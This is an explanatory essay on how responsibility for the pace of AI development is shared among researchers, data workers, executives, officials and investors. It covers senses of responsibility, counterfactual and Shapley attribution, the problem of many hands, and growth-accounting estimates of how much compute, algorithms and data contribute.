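# Who is responsible for the speed of AI development: researchers, data workers, executives, officials and investors

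## What it means to share out responsibility for the speed of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people use intelligence for, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Its most capable products today are large models. Developers train these models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well on very large amounts of text and other material.

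Many people affect how soon a model with a new ability arrives. Researchers find better training methods. Data workers write, label and grade the material that models learn from. Executives decide what their companies build and when they release it. Public officials approve data centres, power supplies and trade in chips, and investors fund the work. Asking who is responsible for the speed of AI means asking how much each of these five groups adds to the pace, how anyone could tell, and whether each deserves blame, credit or neither.

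### One model, from funding to release

A hypothetical example shows what each group supplies. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models of its time, plans a successor to its current model. It raises several billion dollars from investors, who expect the new model to earn the money back. Much of the money goes on chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them, together called compute. Officials have to approve parts of this. A county board votes on the building permit, a utility regulator rules on the grid connection, and a trade ministry abroad may have to license the export of the chips.

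While data centers are being built, researchers run smaller experiments to find methods that get more performance from the same compute. Data workers prepare training material. Some are low-paid annotators who label images or rank pairs of answers, and others are doctors or programmers who write hard problems and solutions under contract. Much of their work goes into post-training, when developers take a model that has already learned from bulk text and train it further on examples, ratings and practice tasks. Executives set the budget, choose between competing research plans, decide how much testing is enough and pick the release date.

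*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the technical part of AI development as a loop. One team settles the task and the dataset, another picks the type of model, and a third trains it many times under different settings and keeps the version that scores best. If the score is too low, the process repeats. Teams also start from software toolkits and ready-trained models that other companies have released, so some contributors to a model have never heard of it. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) study AI in systems whose failure can injure people. They count data suppliers, engineers, project managers, investors and regulators among those involved, and think it infeasible to document every decision these people make that could affect safety. Decisions that affect the speed of development are at least as numerous.

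### Acceleration

Acceleration is how much earlier, in calendar time, an AI capability arrives than it would have in a stated comparison case. Suppose a model that can keep a small company's accounts unaided appears in March. Without one investor's money it would have appeared in May, because another investor would have stepped in by then. That investor accelerated the capability by two months. Compared with a world in which nobody had ever invested in large models, the same capability might be ten years early. Both figures can be right, so people who disagree about them may agree on every fact and be using different comparison cases.

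An acceleration can be a one-off shift or a lasting change of pace. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* draws this distinction for human progress as a whole, plotting the value of humanity's condition over time as a curve, v(t). An "advancement" moves the whole future curve earlier by a fixed amount δ, giving v(t + δ). A "speed-up" compresses the curve by a factor γ, giving v(γt). If γ is 1.01, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A curve of AI capability can be shifted or compressed in the same way.

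Suppose a laboratory builds a tool that makes all AI research 10 per cent faster. If nobody else would ever have built it, the gain keeps growing, so after ten years the field is where it would otherwise have been after eleven. If a competitor would have built the same tool a year later, the gain stops growing after that year, leaving the field shifted forward by about one month. Ord thinks most possible speed-ups are probably of this second kind, because someone would have brought them about anyway. Agriculture, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world. Many AI laboratories pursue the same results, which is a reason to treat any single contribution as a shift of this kind until someone shows that it was more.

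### Four senses of responsibility

*Hart on Responsibility* quotes a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of everyone on board, got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" means that the captain had a duty to keep people safe, and the second means that he caused the loss. The word has other meanings, and four of them matter for the speed of AI. A leak in a block of flats can illustrate them.

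*Causal responsibility* means only being a cause of what happened. If a washing-machine hose bursts and water runs into the flat below, the tenant who switched the machine on is causally responsible, even if the hose was new and the tenant had fitted it correctly.

To be *morally responsible* for something is to deserve blame or credit for it. For example, a tenant who has already flooded the neighbours twice deserves blame for going out with the bath running, while a tenant who sees the water coming and moves the neighbour's piano out of its way deserves credit.

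*Role responsibility* is what a job or position requires. The caretaker has to keep the building's main valve in working order, whether or not a pipe ever leaks.

*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to help change a situation, whether or not one is to blame for it. A neighbour who is at home during a leak and knows where the valve is ought to close it. Philosophers also call this remedial responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), because it concerns what someone can do to put a harm right and stop it from happening again.

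These senses overlap but are not the same. Ryan and colleagues treat causal responsibility as generally necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. They also list legal liability, which can fall on someone who caused nothing, as when the law holds one person liable for what another did. People arguing over AI often slip from one sense to another. "Investors' money made this model possible" is a causal statement. To conclude that investors are to blame for the model, one would also have to show that they knew what they were paying for, that they had a real choice, and that the model's early arrival was a bad thing. A data worker who grades answers for a contractor, and never learns what the grades are for, may well have contributed to a model without deserving blame or credit for when it arrived.

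### Counterfactual contribution

The most common way to put a number on causal responsibility is to ask what would have happened without the person. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction: the value of the world with the agent, minus the value of the world without the agent. For speed, the quantity is a date:

A's counterfactual contribution = arrival date without A − actual arrival date.

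If the capability comes in March and would have come in May without A, A's contribution is two months. This definition is clear and often the right one for a person deciding whether to take part, but it causes problems when somebody adds up the contributions.

In a case Sempere retells, Alice and Bob each put $1,000 into a project that costs $2,000 and yields 15 units of benefit. The project would have failed if either had kept their money, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 15. Those contributions add up to 30, twice the actual benefit. Similarly, if an AI model needs both an investor's money and a researcher's method to arrive a year early, each has accelerated it by a full year, and their contributions add up to two years. If progress would stop whenever any one of the five groups was missing, each group's contribution would be all of the progress, and the contributions would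 add up to five times the progress that occurred.

Counterfactual contributions can also add up to less than the total. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so on this measure neither contributed anything, since the other would have supplied it. In Sempere's AI example, ten people copy GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, and put it online for anyone to use, and the first copy does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual contribution to the damage is zero, because the other nine would have done the same anyway. Sempere takes such cases as grounds for using the Shapley value instead, a rule for dividing a joint result so that the shares always add up to the total. A more modest conclusion is that Alice's 15 correctly measures how much would have been lost if she had withdrawn, but not what part of the project was hers,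 so it cannot support a statement such as "investors account for a third of the speed".

The months by which AI development is sped up are a fixed quantity, so it makes sense to want shares of them that add up, but blame may not work that way. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman gives the example of several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a car. If they split the blame equally, each could reduce his own share by recruiting more pushers. Zimmerman concludes that every willing participant bears full responsibility. The philosopher Joel Feinberg prefers to grade responsibility by how much each person contributed, though he admits that the grading is seldom precise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, neither view requires a fixed amount of responsibility to be divided among the participants. A small share of the acceleration therefore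 does not necessarily mean a small amount of blame.

### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole body, and Thompson rejected both as distortions. He proposed asking whether each person's acts helped cause the outcome and whether that person acted willingly.

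Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe the four levels at which she found it. First, no one in a software company makes all the development decisions. Second, separate teams write separate parts of a program, often on top of code from outside. Third, the finished program depends on other programs. Fourth, when something goes wrong, the fault may lie in the code, the machine it runs on or the connection between them. Machine learning adds to the problem, because a pretrained model used in a new system is itself the work of many people.

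There are two ways to understand the problem of many hands, and they call for different remedies. In Thompson's version, many people contributed and it is hard to find out who did what. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines the problem more strictly. It arises when people can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual in it responsible. Better records would help with the first problem but not the second, in which everybody's conduct is on record and none of it is bad enough to explain the result.

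Responsibility is hard to assign even for a single disaster. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014) examines the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the financial crisis that began in 2007. In its 567-page report, the commission on the 2001 attacks deliberately blamed no individual, and its best-known finding was a "failure of imagination". The oil spill commission did better by tracing the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes. Thompson recommends describing the outcome narrowly. No one person caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but particular people skipped the usual precautions when drilling a particular well.

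The speed of AI development gives investigators much less to examine than the spill did. The spill had a date, a place and eleven dead workers, and a president appointed people to explain it. To say that an AI capability arrived eight months early is to compare the date it arrived with the date it would otherwise have arrived, and investigators would have to agree on that second date before they could begin.

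Fault is also missing. Nissenbaum's account of blame, taken from Feinberg, requires that a person caused a harm through faulty action. Accident investigators look for a skipped inspection or an ignored warning, but a model usually comes early because many people did their jobs well.

As actors multiply and effects move further into the future, each contribution becomes smaller and harder to single out, and people stop feeling accountable for it, according to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, which uses climate change as its example. AI is a close parallel, though contributions to its speed can't be added up in tonnes as greenhouse gas emissions can. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist note that people's actions now often create the possibility of harm rather than direct harm, which gives the problem of many hands more scope. Any danger from faster AI is mostly of this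 kind.

Thompson's advice still has some use. No one person decides the speed of AI, but identifiable people do decide to cut a model's testing from twelve weeks to four, vote on a data centre or sign a funding round. Thompson warns that listing these decisions will not completely close the gap in responsibility, because the outcome of an organisation's failure can exceed the sum of what its members did.

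### Why a share may be blame or credit

Most disasters at least come with agreement that they were bad. Acceleration does not, and the disagreement is deep.

Those who think faster AI is harmful mainly argue that society needs time to prepare. Researchers need years to learn how to test and control very capable systems, legislatures need years to write laws, and workers need years to change trades. If the systems come a year sooner and this preparation does not speed up, society has a year less to prepare. Some possible errors, such as losing control of a powerful system or making weapons of mass destruction easy to obtain, may be impossible to recover from. Ord cites an older form of the worry from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that humanity endangers itself when its technology outruns its wisdom. Ord calculates that if bringing progress forward by δ years also brings the end of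 humanity forward by δ years, total value changes by about −v₀δ, where v₀ is the value of a year at today's level. Humanity still has the same good years in the future, but it loses about δ years at today's level.

People who think faster AI is beneficial start from the harm of delay. If AI helps to cure a disease, people die of it in every month the cure is delayed, and delay likewise prolongs poverty that cheaper goods and services would relieve. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, examines the standard general argument that progress has made life better, so getting all of it sooner is a lasting gain. If humanity's end has a fixed date, the argument holds, and bringing progress forward by δ years is worth about (v_τ − v₀)δ, where v₀ is the value of a year now and v_τ the value of a year at the end. In effect, δ years at today's level are replaced by δ years at the final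 level. Faster progress might also get humanity past some dangers sooner, in which case it can be good even if the date of the end shifts too.

Ord thinks the value of faster progress depends on whether it brings humanity's end closer, and since nobody knows, he considers the general case for speed undermined. He suggests either finding out more about that connection or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. The second option would divide people within each of the five groups. For example, an investor who pays for better testing and one who pays for a larger training run both speed up some part of AI development, but a person may credit the first and blame the second.

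## How compute, algorithms and data set the pace

It helps to estimate how much compute, methods and data each contribute to the speed of AI development before attributing that speed to the people who supply them. Economists have long done something similar for national economies. In 1957 Robert Solow estimated how much of the growth in American output came from extra machinery and labour, and attributed the rest to technical change. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, and the method growth accounting.

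### Growth accounting for AI

The AI version needs three quantities. Y is the capability of a model on some scale, C is the compute that went into training it, and A is the level of its algorithms. The usual assumption is that better methods stretch compute, so that capability depends on the two multiplied together:

Y = F(A × C)

If a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency (A) has doubled. The product of A and the amount of compute used (C) is called effective compute.

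When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. (The rule is exact for growth in logarithms, which all the shares below use.) So

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a system's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the system completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the elasticity (ε) of this horizon to training compute is about 0.45, meaning that, with other inputs fixed, one per cent more compute makes the horizon about 0.45 per cent longer, and ten times the compute makes it about 2.8 times as long. The estimate comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same methods.

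Nobody can observe A directly, so analysts measure how fast Y and C grow, estimate ε, and take the growth of A to be whatever makes the equation balance. Whitfill and colleagues find that A grew about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. The interval is wide partly because any error in the other measurements ends up in the estimate of A. If a company trained a model on more compute than outsiders believe, for example, the extra capability will look like better methods.

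### How fast the inputs are growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates of growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data on individual models has been scarce since 2024. The world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from bulk text. Estimates that include later stages put the efficiency gain at 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

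Compute's share of the growth depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold and compute accounts for 58 per cent of the growth. If algorithms improve 10-fold, compute's share falls to 40 per cent.

Data has no comparable growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what developers spend on it. The formula has no term for data either, so better filtering of web text, problems written by experts and answers graded by annotators count as algorithmic progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If that is right, the people who design, collect and write training material deserve much of the credit that inventors of methods seem to get under the formula.

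### An experiment on professional work

Most of these estimates use test scores, but Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how much faster people work with AI. The more than 500 participants were consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online after a screening that rejected about nine in ten applicants. Merali randomly assigned each participant to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing a test of two designs and comparing vendors' contracts. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 if expert graders scored it at least 5 out of 7.

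Merali found that the time people took fell by about 8.3 per cent for each year later the model they used was released, and by about 6 per cent for each tenfold increase in its training compute. Compute grew roughly sixfold a year over the period, so it accounted for 4.8 of the 8.3 points. Merali attributed the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms. The paper's headline split is 56 per cent compute and 44 per cent algorithms, although 4.8 out of 8.3 is 58 per cent, and the closing discussion gives 58 and 42.

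The split is much less certain than the overall trend. The estimate for compute has a p-value of about 0.31, so an effect at least this large would turn up about three times in ten if compute made no difference. Newer models also tended to be larger, so comparing models by compute alone probably overstates the importance of compute by including some of the benefit of newer methods.

The split between compute and algorithms also depends on which output one measures. When Merali had the models do the analytical and writing tasks alone, ten times the compute raised the average grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6. People working with a model scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. The quality of assisted work therefore did not grow, so there was no gain to divide between compute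 and algorithms.

### What the residual contains

A growth rate for A does not show what researchers did to produce it. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to individual changes. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but combining the changes gave only 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates for the changes they had not tested, the total at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

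They attribute most of the difference to improvements whose value grows with scale. The largest is the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It processes a whole passage at once, whereas the long short-term memory network (LSTM) it replaced reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating both designs' results to 2023 levels of compute gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

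The other improvement was a better way to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Advice from 2020 favoured bigger models, but in 2022 researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in step. At 2023 scale, this correction gave a further 3.7-fold gain. All the improvements that work equally well at any scale added 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the new division of compute account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

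This result is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023 had. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the slopes of the two curves by 25 per cent, the two improvements still accounted for most of the gain. They ran no experiments on training data, and a factor of 6.5 in the original 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained. The period they studied ends in 2023, before developers came to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

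They also show that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on what one compares against. Their example is a series of ever-larger transformers that use mixture of experts, an improvement that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Compared with LSTMs, the algorithmic efficiency of these models grows about 63 per cent a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

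### When better methods need more compute

A and C are not separate inputs if the value of a method depends on compute, although growth accounting treats them as separate, with separate suppliers. The table illustrates this with a simplified example loosely based on the transformer. It gives effective compute, with the old method on the old budget set at 1.

| | Old compute | 100 times the compute |
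|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 100 |
| New method | 8 | 8,000 |

Effective compute grew 8,000-fold. Compute itself grew 100-fold, so growth accounting attributes the remaining 80-fold to algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 51 per cent of the growth and methods for 49 per cent. But without the extra compute, effective compute would have reached only 8, which is 1,000 times lower and removes 77 per cent of the growth on the same scale. Without the new method it would have reached 100, which is 80 times lower and removes 49 per cent. These two counterfactual contributions add up to 126 per cent because the growth that required both compute and the new method is counted twice, as the whole value of Alice and Bob's project was.

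The overlap is a tenfold gain that developers get only with both the method and the compute. Measuring A as a residual credits researchers with all of that gain. Attributing part of it to compute shifts some credit to the investors who paid for the chips and the officials who approved the data centres and power lines. Giving them all the credit would be just as arbitrary, since the same hardware would have delivered an eightieth as much with the old method.

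Compute also affects which methods researchers discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that works best at large scale may look modest in a small trial, so a laboratory without much compute could test it and reject it. Larger developers therefore gain more from the same published idea.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the standard formula is wrong. To show how wrong it could be, they give an extreme alternative:

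Y = min(A, C) × C

If C is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better method. If AI development worked like this, officials who stopped compute from growing would eventually stop capability from growing too, however many good ideas researchers had.

However, they also offer another explanation of Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have found methods that suit very large training runs because their employers were paying for such runs. If compute had stayed scarce, they would have had more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as many academic laboratories already do. The new method's 8 in the table would then be too low, and the extra compute's share of the credit would be less than 77 per cent. The experiments cannot settle this, because they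 compare methods that researchers invented while compute was growing.

AI models add another link between algorithms and compute, because they now do part of the research. Better models speed up the search for better methods, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop could sustain an acceleration without more staff or compute if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent at most. They get this by taking the fourfold speed-up from AI that engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a survey, and spreading it over a 16-point gain on the index. The engineers probably overstated the speed-up. The research that models do also takes compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own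 coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### If compute grew more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues build the dependence of A on compute into a model. Their equation for algorithmic progress is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much more experimental compute helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so over time the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, then

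growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Halving compute growth therefore halves capability growth. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which researchers' labour contributes to new methods. Using figures for OpenAI, whose staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth then cuts capability growth by about 45 per cent.

Compute has a far larger role in these estimates than in Merali's split. Because the equations are linear in growth rates, if compute stopped growing, about 90 per cent of the growth would disappear in the version with labour, and all of it in the version without. Merali's 56 per cent is what compute adds if algorithms improve at the same pace regardless. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress also slows when experiments become scarce.

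In this model, labour explains little of the growth only because staff numbers grew much more slowly than compute, even though Whitfill and colleagues give labour about twice the weight of compute within research. Labour would explain more of the growth if staff numbers grew two- to threefold a year, which is Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the leading companies. How far researchers could make up for missing compute is a separate and disputed question.

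The model's conclusions rest on strong assumptions. Its main version treats experimental compute as the only input to research, which rules out a "software-only singularity", or runaway improvement of algorithms by AI systems without more hardware. It also assumes that the elasticity of the time horizon to compute stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on 30 results from the two model families, and a straight line fitted fairly well, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top. Most importantly, compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which by itself cannot show that one drives the other.

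Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under these assumptions, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing on its old trend. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays would be longer if extra compute helps less at larger scales, as the flattening at the top suggests it might.

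### Where the money goes

Developers' spending shows how much compute goes into research rather than into the models the public sees. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI inputs, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for customers. The $5 billion is partly guesswork because it relies on reports of documents shown to investors before the year ended. Epoch AI then estimated what it cost to train the versions OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5, from the likely number of chips, the length of the training run and the hourly rental price of a chip.

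These final training runs cost about a tenth of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
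|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be at least 12.2 per cent. The table also measures spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

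The rest of the money goes on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that the companies never release. In growth accounting, C usually counts only the final run, so the compute used for experiments, around nine-tenths of the spending in OpenAI's case, is counted as better algorithms. Other companies also get some of the benefit, since a rival that learns which experiments worked can skip the ones that failed.

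According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and 58 per cent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) puts the figure at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that $2.38 billion of this went on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

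### Why a share of cost is not a share of contribution

Merali's closing discussion also puts compute's share at 58 per cent, but the match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence, so neither confirms the other. Anthropic's figure describes what the company paid for in one year, while Merali's describes how much faster people worked with newer models.

Economists have a reason to connect an input's cost with its contribution. Suppose Anthropic spends its budget as well as it can, so that an extra dollar adds the same output wherever it goes, and suppose that one per cent more of everything produces one per cent more output. Increasing compute by one per cent would cost $73 million, or 0.58 per cent of the budget, so it would raise output by 0.58 per cent. Under these conditions, the elasticity of output to compute equals compute's share of cost. Cunningham and colleagues apply this equality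 to research spending alone to estimate how fast total research effort grows.

The conditions often fail. Anthropic's operating expenses include serving customers and marketing, which do little to speed up the next model. Anthropic also says it is short of compute and attributes part of its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A company that cannot get all the chips it wants would gain more from spending an extra dollar on chips than on anything else, so compute's elasticity would be higher than its share of cost.

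Many of the most valuable inputs do not appear in the accounts. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer produced about 72 per cent of the algorithmic gains they could trace, but its share of Anthropic's costs is zero because any developer could read the 2017 paper for free. Work can also move between lines of the accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so tasks that once appeared as programmers' pay now appear partly as compute.

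People usually want to know more than even a correct elasticity can show. An input's contribution to growth is its elasticity multiplied by its own growth rate. If a company spends half its budget on chips and half on staff, and the number of chips triples while the staff stays the same, the chips account for all the growth, even though each input took half the budget. An elasticity also describes only small changes. It can be used to predict how one per cent fewer chips would affect a model's capability, but not the effect of having no chips or no researchers, since there would then be no model.

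## Researchers and the test of replacement

An elasticity predicts the effect of a small change, and few changes are smaller than one researcher joining or leaving a frontier developer. Many researchers think their own effect on the speed of AI is smaller still, because someone else would do the job if they did not. Written out, the argument is:

1. If I turn this job down, the developer will give it to someone else.
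2. That person will be nearly as good at it as I would have been.
3. No other AI work will suffer because that person took the job.
4. So my taking the job adds almost nothing to the speed of AI.

The argument fails without the third premise, which people seldom state. Replaceability, meaning how fully and how soon others would make up for a person's absence, also comes in degrees. A researcher is 90 per cent replaceable if others would make up nine-tenths of the lost work.

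### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 equally good researchers work on AI methods, and that a 1 per cent increase in their labour raises the pace of research by 0.3 per cent (an elasticity of 0.3). One more researcher then raises the amount of labour by 0.05 per cent and the pace by 0.015 per cent. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that brings the field forward by about 1.3 hours. If a replacement would have made 90 per cent of this contribution, the gain is about 8 minutes.

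The estimate stays small under other reasonable assumptions. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an elasticity of about two-thirds for compute, which leaves one-third for labour if the two add up to one. Whitfill and colleagues reverse these weights, which would raise the estimate from 1.3 hours to 2.9. The example also covers only research on methods. If methods supply about half of the growth in capability, as in the growth accounting above, the effect on when a capability arrives is about half as large.

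If a researcher has an idea a month before anyone else would have, and the whole field can go no further without it, that researcher has moved AI forward by 730 hours, about 550 times as much as the first researcher does in a year. Other work usually continues in the meantime, so the gain is smaller. An idea that makes training 10 per cent more efficient is worth about 13 days of growth when effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Models that come out during the month arrive up to 13 days early. Once a rival has the same idea, the only lasting gain is any extra research the head start made possible.

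### Who fills the gap

How replaceable a researcher is depends less on how many people apply to OpenAI than on how many would enter AI research from outside. Suppose a researcher turns down OpenAI, so OpenAI hires someone from Google, Google hires from a university, and the university hires a graduate who would otherwise have gone into finance. AI research loses only the difference between what the first researcher and the graduate would contribute, plus some training time. But if everyone capable of the work already does it, OpenAI can fill its vacancy within a week and a post elsewhere will still stay empty.

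Many people seem to be entering the field, because the leading companies could not all have grown as fast as Cunningham and colleagues report by hiring only from one another. But newcomers take time to become as good as the people they replace, and a few people may have no close substitute.

Developers pay some researchers as if they could not be replaced. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, describes two departures from Google in 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, had returned to Google in a $2 billion deal and helped lead its Gemini models before he left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic with two colleagues. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then reportedly lost about $270 billion in market value over two trading sessions.

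These sums do not measure how much either researcher speeds up AI. A developer pays for an advantage over its rivals, and Shazeer's move shifted an advantage from Google to OpenAI without changing the number of people working on AI. The fall in the share price may also reflect what investors thought the departures revealed about Google. A researcher can therefore be worth billions to an employer while doing much less to speed up the field.

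Even Google's loss is hard to see from outside. Its new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led several rankings of AI capability in October 2026, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. That is weak evidence that Google replaced the people it lost, because they may have done much of the work on the model before they left.

### Ideas that others were about to find

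If a researcher had not found an idea, someone else could have found it, or a different idea could have taken its place. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to language models overlap, so leaving one out would usually reduce the total gain by less than that improvement achieves on its own.

Some research is also routine enough that many people could do it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set score in the shortest time on fixed hardware. METR found in July 2026 that the average size of each improvement had held steady since early 2025. Two of the most active contributors gave METR estimates that imply a 1 per cent gain takes about 16 hours of labour, worth $2,400. If one contributor had stayed away, someone else could probably have put in those hours.

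The transformer was a much larger step, but nobody knows how much later another team would have found it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024 for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). One thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. Another suspected most progress comes from exceptional experiments, but companies run these anyway. If both are right, the few people who do the best work can still be replaceable, because other good researchers would have seen the same opportunity.

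The people hardest to replace are probably those who persuade an organisation to pursue an idea that other able people consider unpromising. If such a person leaves, the developer may hire someone equally skilled who uses the same compute on a different idea.

### Whether people or compute are scarce

A researcher can be irreplaceable and still add little speed if everyone is waiting for chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a developer short of chips can largely make up for the shortage by hiring researchers. If σ is close to 0, hiring researchers without adding chips adds little, much as hiring drivers without adding lorries does little to increase deliveries.

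Forethought's interviewees considered a case in which each employee of an AI company got 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, or 900 times as much thinking in total. Compute for experiments kept growing as before, and the company had enough additional compute to run the copies. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most thought the time experiments take to run would be the main limit, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

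A speed-up of 2 to 20 times from a 900-fold increase implies an average labour elasticity between 0.10 and 0.44, a range that includes the 0.3 in the worked example. The evidence for this range is thin, because Forethought found the five people through its own contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

The researchers expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing code takes most of the time. They disagreed about how far small experiments can replace large ones. One said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers may do nothing for GPT-2 but still work on the larger GPT-3.

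Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to give two conflicting estimates of how easily compute can replace research labour. The main model suggests that the two are strong substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu account for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the newest models, σ is about 0, meaning that labour and compute can hardly replace each other. They had little data on research compute or wages, and they suggest randomised trials as a better test.

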